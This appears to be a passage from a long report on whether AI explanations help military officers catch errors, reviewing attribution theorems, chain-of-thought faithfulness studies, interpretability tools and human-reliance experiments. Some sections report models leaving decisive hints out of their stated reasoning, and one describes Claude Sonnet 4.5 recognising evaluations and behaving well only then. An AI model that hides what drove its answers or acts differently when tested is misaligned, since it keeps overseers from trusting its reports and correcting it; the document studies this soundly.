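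The theorem assumes that the feature can vary smoothly around its present value and that the reference includes values further away, as a blank picture does. It also assumes that the model could have been any of a wide range of functions, including ones made of straight segments joined together. This second assumption holds for ordinary neural networks but not for simple models. If the user knows that a model is linear, most of these methods describe it correctly.

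Training might never produce the awkward models used in a worst-case proof, so the theorem alone doesn't show that real heat maps are useless. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They changed individual features and checked whether the explanations had predicted how the networks responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and some other simple methods did much better on a few of the tables, but on images every method was close to guessing.

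The image results are slightly less damaging than they sound, because each feature was only one of 4,096 pixels, whereas an officer would ask whether the whole patch of gravel matters. The theorem extends to groups of features, so it applies to patches too, but the experiments do not show how often explanations of whole patches fail in practice.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe a method that does work, in which an engineer changes the feature many times, runs the model each time and records the output. For example, if ten pixels might contain a watermark and the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90 percent of the models that react to the watermark, without wrongly flagging any that don't. General-purpose heat maps are attractive because they don't require the engineer to decide on a question first, as this method does.

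### Newer theorems

Work from 2025 and 2026 has extended these results without overturning them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) examined methods that satisfy the usual mathematical requirements, including completeness and linearity. If the model is smooth enough, all of them give roughly the gradient multiplied by the input, and for a linear model they give exactly that. The theoretical elegance of the more complicated methods is therefore less useful than it seems, and maps based on that product are the ones that still showed the bird's outline after the scrambling.

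*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features that tend to occur together can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features. The core proof assumes only that equally good models can rely on different features. It is four lines long, and the proof checker Lean has verified it.

Suppose the tube and the gravel nearly always appear together, and the army retrains its detector every month. In March the detector happens to rely on the tube, and in April on the gravel, with the same accuracy both times. A faithful ranking of the features has to change between March and April, so a stable ranking will be wrong in one of the two months unless it leaves the order of the two features open.

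Explanations that change over time should worry an auditor more than the officer. The officer wants to know about the detector running now, so a changed explanation in April would be a useful warning. But a list of the most important features, written once and kept on file to show that the system is traceable, could be false a month later even if everyone prepared it honestly.

All of these results concern honest mistakes, but people can also make explanations misleading on purpose, as Krishna and colleagues note.

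### Reasons that language models write

A language model can explain itself in words, both in its answer and in the preceding chain of thought, which Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to preserve. Suppose a model reads a folder of reports about the suspicious vehicle, one of which mentions that the colonel is convinced it is a launcher. The model concludes that the vehicle is a launcher and cites the tube on its back. If the model would have concluded otherwise without the colonel's opinion, its explanation omits something that changed its answer.

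To test whether a model's explanation matches what it computed, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular option. When the answer switches to that option, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

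Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose parameters are public, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints included a professor's opinion, an earlier answer by the model itself, a label hidden in the question's metadata and improperly obtained information. The share of cases in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this share better than its size did. The reasoning acknowledged hints about an earlier answer least often, at 35.5 percent, followed by opinions like the professor's, at 53.9 percent. These two low rates are a bad sign for a headquarters, where reports are full of senior people's opinions and earlier assessments.

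Most users see only the answer, which is usually much less informative than the reasoning before it. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words connected with the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading one:

| Where words connected with the hint appeared | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| In the reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
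| In the answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which had the best score for its reasoning, left the hint out of the answer in 92.5 percent of these cases after mentioning it in the reasoning. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B did not mention it in any of 819 answers. This supports keeping the chain of thought, since an investigator who had it would find the colonel's opinion far more often than an officer who read only the two-page assessment. However, the word search may overcount acknowledgments, because some of the words, such as "source" and "pattern", can turn up in a long chain of thought for unrelated reasons.

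The percentages also depend on who or what does the checking. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), another paper from the same project, three automatic checkers examined the same material and classed 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 percent of cases as faithful. If a supplier advertised a model as 80 percent faithful, the figure would mean little without the name of the checker. The higher figures in the newer experiments also do not prove that models have improved since Chen and colleagues tested them.

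In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the hint test. They argue that a short text cannot list everything that influenced a computation spread over a whole network, so reasoning that omits the hint may be incomplete but not false. They ran the test on three small models and got the usual discouraging result, with at least 80 percent of cases counted as unfaithful. They then examined those cases in other ways.

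In one check, the researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20 percent of cases in many of the experiments, and in up to 60 percent for one model. A further analysis found that a hint can affect the answer partly through the written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. For example, the colonel's opinion might lead a model to write at length about the tube and skip over the fuel hoses, and that one-sided account might then produce the conclusion. An officer who read the account would not learn about the colonel's opinion, but could check the picture for the tube and the hoses.

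Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the hint about a professor, one model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts for close to 90 percent of the questions, while the other two stayed below 50 percent. With hints hidden in metadata or visual marks, the extra attempts hardly raised the share of questions with a mention. They take the first model's result as evidence that it had left the hint out for brevity. But a model with only a 13 percent chance of mentioning the hint on each attempt would mention it at least once in 16 attempts 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.87^16 = 0.89), and the officer reads only one assessment.

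The distinction between incomplete and false reasoning is sound, but it matters less to the officer than to a researcher. If the colonel's opinion decided the answer, an explanation that doesn't mention it omits what the officer most needed to know.

Written reasoning may also become less useful as models improve. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If a model no longer needs to write something down to use it, even a complete record of its text will omit more of what influenced the answer.

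### Reading internal activity

Interpretability researchers instead examine the network itself and try to work out what the numbers inside it represent while it is running. For years Anthropic's team aimed to break a network into understandable parts and explain fully how those parts produce its behavior. This has proved difficult, and in December 2026 Lindsey, a member of the team, announced that it had turned to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Translating internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools in some of its monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

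*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these translators, which consists of two copies of the model under study. The first writes a description of a list of numbers taken from inside the model. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close, on the theory that a description must contain the right information if the second copy can rebuild the numbers from it.

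During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions showed that the model represented some situations as tests without mentioning this in its written output, and other methods supported the finding. A hint can also influence an answer without appearing in the text, so the officer might one day use a tool like this to find out about the colonel's opinion. But the training does not directly reward true descriptions. A false detail could survive if it did not hurt the reconstruction, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to check their most important findings by other means.

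A newer method makes explanations easier to check. Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to produce examples instead of descriptions. Given a pattern of internal activity, it writes passages that should trigger that pattern strongly. Anyone with access to the original model can run the passages through it and measure whether they do. The passages triggered the intended pattern strongly for 89 percent of a set of previously identified patterns that Feng had kept out of training. A person still has to guess what the passages have in common, and knowing what a pattern represents does not establish that it determined the model's answer.

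Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year before Lindsey's announcement. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving specific problems and measuring the results.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence that networks are hopelessly tangled. In an early image network, one well-known unit responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and hardly any unit in the last layer made sense. Cammarata attributes this mostly to ordinary design flaws. After later improvements to the design, with the same training data and network size, 99 to 100 percent of the units in the last layer became easy to interpret.

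Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, a launcher detector might not be opaque in principle, at least to a specialist with plenty of time. The specialist would still have to work out how thousands of understandable units produced a particular score.

### Finding large errors with partial explanations

Defenders of explanations can accept most of these results and still argue that a partial explanation is worth having. A crude tool might reveal that a detector relies on the background of a picture or on a watermark, even if the tool cannot account for the detector's exact score.

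Nanda and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the company's existing tests for misaligned behavior (behavior contrary to its developers' intentions), the new model's failure rate fell to 0 percent. However, the model had also become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. When the interpretability team found a pattern of internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model was running, the measured failure rate rose to about 8 percent. The team did not understand the rest of the network, and the subtraction only partly solved the problem, but it showed that the 0 percent result was badly misleading.

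Belloni and colleagues exposed their radar classifier's reliance on the background in much the same way. In both cases, researchers found the error by removing something and running the model again. Neither group had to trust a heat map or a written explanation, although either might have suggested what to remove. A large change in the result is good evidence that the model depends on whatever the researchers removed, but a small change does not rule out every other fault.

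Both discoveries also came from specialists with time to experiment. The officer could run a simple version of the same test if the screen had a tool for covering part of the image and running the detector again. This might take less than a second for a small network, and a sharp drop in the score would be direct evidence about this particular box. But the detector might be reacting to the cover itself, because its training images never showed a launcher beside a plain gray square. Covering the gravel with sand from a neighboring part of the image would be a fairer test.

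## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch errors

The officer's screen may give a reason, such as a colored patch or the sentence "raised tube visible". To study how people use such reasons, researchers have given participants advice from an AI that is sometimes wrong and shown only some of them an explanation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these experiments, found that most of the experiments used crowd workers, who do short online tasks for small payments. They lose at most a bonus for a mistake, so the results can suggest but not prove how an officer would behave.

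### Counting the errors people accept

Someone who accepts every AI recommendation will be right whenever the AI is right, so an experiment has to count separately how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found papers that claimed to measure reliance but recorded only how much people changed their decisions after seeing the AI's output. By that measure, a doctor who drops a correct diagnosis for a wrong one counts the same as a doctor who corrects a mistake.

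Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, counted both. Their 125 participants were high school graduates who judged a language model's answers to questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The questions were meant to be too hard for them to solve but easy enough that they could follow an explanation. Each person saw four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. The groups differed in what they saw beside the answer:

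| Shown with the answer | All answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% |

People who read the model's full reasoning agreed with it more often, but they accepted as many wrong answers as people who saw no explanation. An officer who behaved this way would approve more real launchers and the same number of fuel trucks. Palod and colleagues write that reasoning traces make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but their counts support this for the one-sided arguments, not for the traces. Showing people arguments for and against gave the best result, but they accepted only about seven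 fewer wrong answers out of nearly a hundred, a difference that could easily be chance.

Participants also said that 83 percent of the one-sided arguments had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5 percent of the reasoning traces. A different model had written the one-sided arguments after the answers were produced, so those arguments could not have described how the first model reached its answers.

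Overall accuracy can hide all this, because it depends on how often the AI is right. If r is the share of its answers that are right, then:

accuracy = r × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − r) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Suppose the participants behaved the same way with an AI that was right 90 percent of the time:

No explanation: 0.9 × 60.4 + 0.1 × 45.8 = 58.9%

Argument for the answer: 0.9 × 74.0 + 0.1 × 42.0 = 70.8%

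Accuracy would rise by almost 12 points even though people let more errors through. A supplier could truthfully advertise that explanations had improved decisions.

### Agreeing with a better AI

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) listed early studies in which people made better decisions with an AI that explained its answers. In every one of them, the AI would have done better still without the people. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people scored 51.1 percent alone and 74.6 percent with the AI, which scored 87 percent by itself. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, anesthesiologists predicting which surgical patients would run short of oxygen scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI, which scored 0.81 by itself.

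Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that people could not improve their accuracy just by always agreeing with the AI. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers. Some judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, and others answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Each group had about 100 people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence. Some also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words in a review or gave a short argument for an LSAT answer.

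On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. Together they were right 89 percent of the time when people saw the AI's confidence score, and 88 percent when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and the LSAT, people did better with an explanation when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average.

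The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation were 5 percent more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could already spot these mistakes, and that they learned to rely on the AI less after seeing such obvious errors.

The team also tried a screen that highlighted the evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then followed the AI's low-confidence answers less often, but their final answers did not improve significantly. To benefit from rejecting the AI's answer, they also had to find the right one.

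Explanations also had little effect on average in a larger set of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference to either result. The analysis measured overall performance, so it could not show whether explanations had the opposing effects that Bansal and colleagues saw.

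Skill at the task mattered much more than explanations. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people classified photographs of birds correctly 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. With the same screen design and AI accuracy, people who looked for fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. If so, training the officer to recognize launchers may improve the review of alerts more than adding an explanation to the screen.

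### Seeing the model's arithmetic

Supporters of interpretable models could object that highlighted words are only post-hoc explanations, which may be unfaithful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested a model that people could read in full. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side with help from a simple formula's predictions. The shorter version of the formula started from a fixed amount and added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Some participants saw the formula, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for both groups, so any difference between the groups had to come from the display.

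Near the end of the experiment, participants saw a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made its estimate far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected the estimate less than those who could not, even though they could work out why it was too high. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices closer to the US average.

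People who saw the short formula were the best at predicting the model's output, but they caught its big mistake less often. Researchers who tested only how well people understood the model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about error detection.

The researchers suspected that the numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In another experiment, with 800 people, some saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message improved everyone's estimates, and those who saw the formula no longer did significantly worse than the others. A notice that the terrain looks unlike the detector's training images might similarly help the officer more than seeing how the detector works. However, the experiment tested laypeople using one simple model, and a trained appraiser might have noticed the unusual combination without help.

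### The cost of checking

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it is too much trouble. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In its simplest form, the idea is that a person checks when:

chance that the AI is wrong × value of catching the error > cost of checking

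On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer much easier. Vasconcelos et al. tested this in five studies with 731 people, most of whom had to find the true exit of a maze from four choices. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

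In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path did not change how often people accepted a wrong exit. People could solve a small maze almost as quickly as they could check the path. In the largest mazes, 50 squares on each side, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits. Matt Turek had reported a similar result from DARPA's program, where explanations improved performance only on hard tasks.

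The form of the explanation also mattered. When the AI wrote its path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong exits as they did without any explanation. The list contained the same information as the highlighted path, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, but only 15 people saw that version.

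The researchers also varied the pay, and people accepted fewer wrong exits when each solved maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. If an AI is wrong one time in five, a check that catches every error is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower one. An officer has far stronger reasons to catch an error than any crowd worker, but may also have less time, and spending longer on one vehicle leaves less time for the next.

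This is the best evidence that explanations can help people catch errors, but it depends on explanations that are unusually easy to check. The researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible flaw, a path through a wall, which anyone can recognize as impossible. When a detector mislabels a fuel truck, its heat map has no such flaw. If it highlights the cylinder on the truck's back, the officer sees a sensible explanation for a wrong label.

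### Explanations from language models

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which might be easier to check than a heat map. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that this depends on the task. In one experiment, 100 people had to work out the missing panel of a visual pattern. In another, 80 people answered LSAT questions. Both experiments split people into groups of 20 and used an AI that was right 60 percent of the time.

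On the visual puzzles, people were right 24.6 percent of the time on their own and between 53.5 and 60.5 percent with the AI. Adding a written explanation, a heat map or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. People who read a written explanation rejected a wrong answer and found the right one in only 16.2 percent of cases.

On the LSAT, written explanations did much better:

| Shown with the AI's LSAT answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
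|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| A language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

People who read the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, and they were more accurate than the AI. This contradicts the earlier LSAT result from Bansal and colleagues, whose expert explanations Cohen and colleagues reused for one of their groups. Each group had only 20 people, and the improvement in error correction comes from 16 more corrected answers out of 80, so the result needs repeating. A plausible reason for the difference between the tasks is that an LSAT question prints its premises on the page, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with them. A verbal description of a visual pattern is more like the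 list of directions through the maze, because the reader has to turn it back into shapes. Even on the LSAT, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

Other recent results are positive but smaller. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations in ordinary language raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16 percent. Someone who had been right half the time would be right about 54 percent of the time. The uncertainty range was from no improvement to 33 percent. Explanations did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice, but breaking the advice into its component parts did, which is a warning for designers who want to show the officer a separate verdict from each sensor.

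Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and combined 1,955 results from 420 papers. This time, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone. The finding is exploratory, because those experiments may have differed from the others in ways besides the explanation, and it does not distinguish correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments that rely on them may understate what professionals would gain. On average, people working with AI still did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

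The newer evidence is therefore more favorable to explanations than the evidence up to 2023, mostly because people make better use of correct advice. The evidence on catching errors is less encouraging. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and others in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on both its right and wrong answers. Links to sources and visible contradictions within an answer made people rely less on the wrong ones. Palod and colleagues also cite work by Sharma and others, in which participants who saw only one kind of explanation found unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as genuine ones. A fluent explanation by itself does little to help people notice that it is false, but a source or a contradiction gives them something to check.

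### Context instead of explanations

Designers could also give people more information about the situation instead of explaining the model. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared these two approaches. Its 180 participants commanded an imaginary spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed path. Six charts described the path, including its speed and heating. Participants made a decision, saw whether the AI agreed and then decided again. The AI was right 60 percent of the time and failed in certain weather conditions.

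One group received a one-sentence explanation of the AI's view, which pointed to two or three of the charts. Another saw three screens beforehand about the probe's position, the weather and the angle of entry. Other groups received both or neither. People with either kind of help made the right final decision about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 70 percent for those with neither.

Srivastava and Feigh conclude that context led to less over-reliance than explanations did, but their evidence is thin. People who saw only the explanation were slightly more likely to switch to the AI's view, but the measure combines good and bad switches, and they report no direct test of the difference between the groups. The context group's data also came from earlier experiments, so they did not randomly assign people to context or explanations.

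The more useful result is that people with context could better identify the conditions in which the AI failed. The failures depended on the weather, which one of the screens showed. For the officer, the equivalent information would be the age of the satellite image, the cloud cover and the regions included in the detector's training data. Good records could supply all of this without anyone having to explain the network.

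### Deciding before seeing the advice

A screen can also hide the AI's recommendation until the officer has looked at the image and made a decision. Researchers call this and similar techniques "cognitive forcing" because they interrupt quick agreement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or must consider another diagnosis before accepting one.

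Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people accepted significantly less wrong advice with cognitive forcing, such as having to answer before seeing the AI's answer, than with ordinary explanations. Cognitive forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Vasconcelos et al. point out that people in this experiment also accepted less of the right advice, so part of the improvement was general suspicion. Participants liked and trusted the most effective designs least. Armed forces can impose an unpopular procedure more easily than a company can, but an officer in a hurry could still enter any first answer just to see the AI's.

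The apartment experiments offer indirect support. In one of them, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 1,000 people price all twelve apartments before telling them that a model would help. This let the researchers measure how far each person then moved toward the model:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's estimate − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.6 million and settles on $1.3 million has a weight of advice of 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.5. Showing people the short formula did not make them follow the model more closely, and it no longer made them worse at correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment. Perhaps they had already noticed the bathrooms when they made their first guess. The researchers did not randomly assign people to guess first or not, so other differences between the experiments could explain the improvement.

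People who decide first can also hold on to a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles in three steps. They were right 37 percent of the time on their own, 49.8 percent after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8 percent after seeing its explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. They apparently rejected a lot of good advice, even though they knew that the AI had been right about 76 percent of the time in the past. The odds that they would switch to a conflicting recommendation fell by about 42 percent for each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale.

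Deciding first takes at least as long as doing the task without help. In the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, people working without help took about 17 seconds per review and a minute per LSAT question. In the Mars task, most of the extra time went to rating each of the six charts separately. If an independent first look took 17 seconds, the reviewer with 670 flagged scenes would need more than three extra hours. An army could save much of that time by requiring a first look only for some alerts, such as those from unfamiliar terrain, but it would then miss errors in scenes that look ordinary.

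### Explanations worth checking

An explanation helps people catch errors when it contains a claim they can check against something they already know or can see, and when checking takes less time than redoing the task. The highlighted path through a large maze meets both conditions, but in a small maze, checking the path saves almost no time.

"Raised tube visible" meets both conditions if the image is clear, because the officer can look for the tube in a second or two. If netting covers the vehicle, the officer cannot check the claim. The officer can see from a red patch over the gravel that something may be wrong with the detector, but cannot tell how much the gravel should have counted. In a two-page assessment from a language model, a sentence that cites a paragraph of an intelligence report is easy to check, but a prediction that the enemy will probably move tonight is hard to check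 unless the model cites its evidence.

The claim must also be true more often for right recommendations than for wrong ones. Suppose the officer reviews the same 670 flagged scenes and approves a vehicle only after seeing the tube that the explanation mentions. If the officer can see one on 80 percent of the 180 real launchers and on 20 percent of the 490 false alarms, this check works as well as the drone picture did, and 60 percent of the approved vehicles are launchers. Now suppose many of the false alarms are fuel trucks whose tanks look like tubes, so that the officer sees a "tube" on 60 percent of them:

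144 / (144 + 294) = 33% of approved vehicles are launchers

The officer works equally hard and reads the same explanation in both cases. Software that looks for a plausible reason after the detector has chosen makes the worse case more likely, because it tends to mention any tube-like shape in the picture. Engineers could find out which case applies before the officer sees the screen by counting how often the stated reason also holds for the detector's known false alarms.

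## Experiments with soldiers and officer cadets

Three recent studies of how people respond to AI advice recruited members of armed forces instead of crowd workers. American cadets identified aircraft, Israeli personnel decided whether to approve strikes, and Australian cadets decided whether to shoot people in video clips. In all three, participants deferred to the machine less than many critics of military AI would expect. None appears to have tested whether an explanation helps soldiers recognize a wrong recommendation.

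### The aircraft task

Civilians did the aircraft task first, in Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's by comparing the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail with a guide.

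After five practice rounds, participants did ten more with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. The first five were easier, and in the harder ones participants could not see one of the three features at all. After they answered, a supposed teammate, either an AI or a human analyst, usually gave an opinion, and they could keep their answer or change it. The teammate was right half the time. Participants also read that the teammate had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested.

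As Horowitz and Kahn expected, people's reliance on the AI depended on how much they already knew about AI. People with the least background were slightly averse to the AI's advice. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own understanding.

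This result should worry anyone planning a one-day course on the launcher detector, because the course might make a skeptical officer overconfident. But Horowitz and Kahn compared different people and did not follow anyone through training. Their measure of background also gave more weight to familiarity and experience than to knowledge. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the results for people with the most background mostly reflect what they said about themselves.

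Horowitz and Kahn thought the public was a fair substitute for military personnel because they saw no reason the two groups would differ on such a simple task, but their next study found a difference.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. The cadets were taking a required course in international relations and earned a bonus of 0.1 percent of the course's points for taking part. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

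To measure errors, they used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture:

| | Public | West Point |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with advice from the AI | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated chance of following advice that was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

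The second and fourth rows seem to contradict each other, but they divide by different numbers. The 3.9 percent is a share of all 516 rounds, including those in which the AI was right and the cadet had no wrong advice to follow. The AI was wrong in about half of them:

West Point: 20 / 258 = 7.8%

Public: 143 / 796 = 18.0%

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues fitted only to rounds with wrong advice. Its results differ slightly from these figures because it also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The regression is more useful for predicting how an officer would respond to a mistaken alert. It estimates that cadets followed about one piece of wrong advice in twelve (uncertainty range 4.4 to 12.1 percent), and that the public followed more than one in six.

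The figures for rejecting right advice are much less informative. Only someone whose first answer was wrong can reject right advice. The cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds. If they did equally well later, the AI's right advice contradicted them in only about 59 of 258 rounds (23 percent). Yet Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections. In most of these, the cadet and the AI were probably both right, so the cadet had no reason to change the answer. These counts cannot support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more likely to discount right advice than to accept wrong advice.

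The finding about wrong advice is sounder, though its cause is unclear. Kahn and colleagues tentatively credit military education and exposure to AI. The cadets did know more about AI than the public and were more skeptical of it. Among the public, people who thought AI was on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, whereas among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points. In the regression, however, neither background in AI nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice.

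The groups differed in other ways too. The public identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to a teammate. The regression adjusts for practice scores but cannot adjust for how seriously people took the task, and future Army officers may have cared more than the public about telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The public also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

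Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the teammate was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent against 4.6 percent). Whether the teammate was an AI or a human made no significant difference. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust, and in a real headquarters it would be, if the description were true. In the experiment, the "extensively tested" teammate was wrong just as often as the other one, yet one sentence about testing, the kind of fact a traceability file contains, made cadets more willing to change their minds.

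In every version of the experiment, the teammate only called the aircraft friendly or enemy and never explained why, so the experiment did not test whether a reason such as "the wings taper" would have helped cadets notice a mistake. The error analysis also leaves out the harder rounds, because participants could not verify the advice when one feature was hidden. Those rounds most resemble the officer's problem with a vehicle under netting.

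### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

In *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied something closer to a real targeting decision. They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. They planned to have participants assess intelligence about a target that came from either an AI or human analysts, according to the University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

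According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky adds that this is a single study with "clear limitations".

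The paper's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the extra detail "explainable AI" features and reports that they also led to more thoughtful evaluations of the system's recommendations, which seems to be the result DARPA had hoped for. A reader's comment on the same page describes the extra detail as three pieces of source data shown with each strike scenario. If that is right, participants learned what information went into the recommendation, but not how the system weighed it. The Pentagon's principle mentions "data sources", which can cover such information even when the model is opaque.

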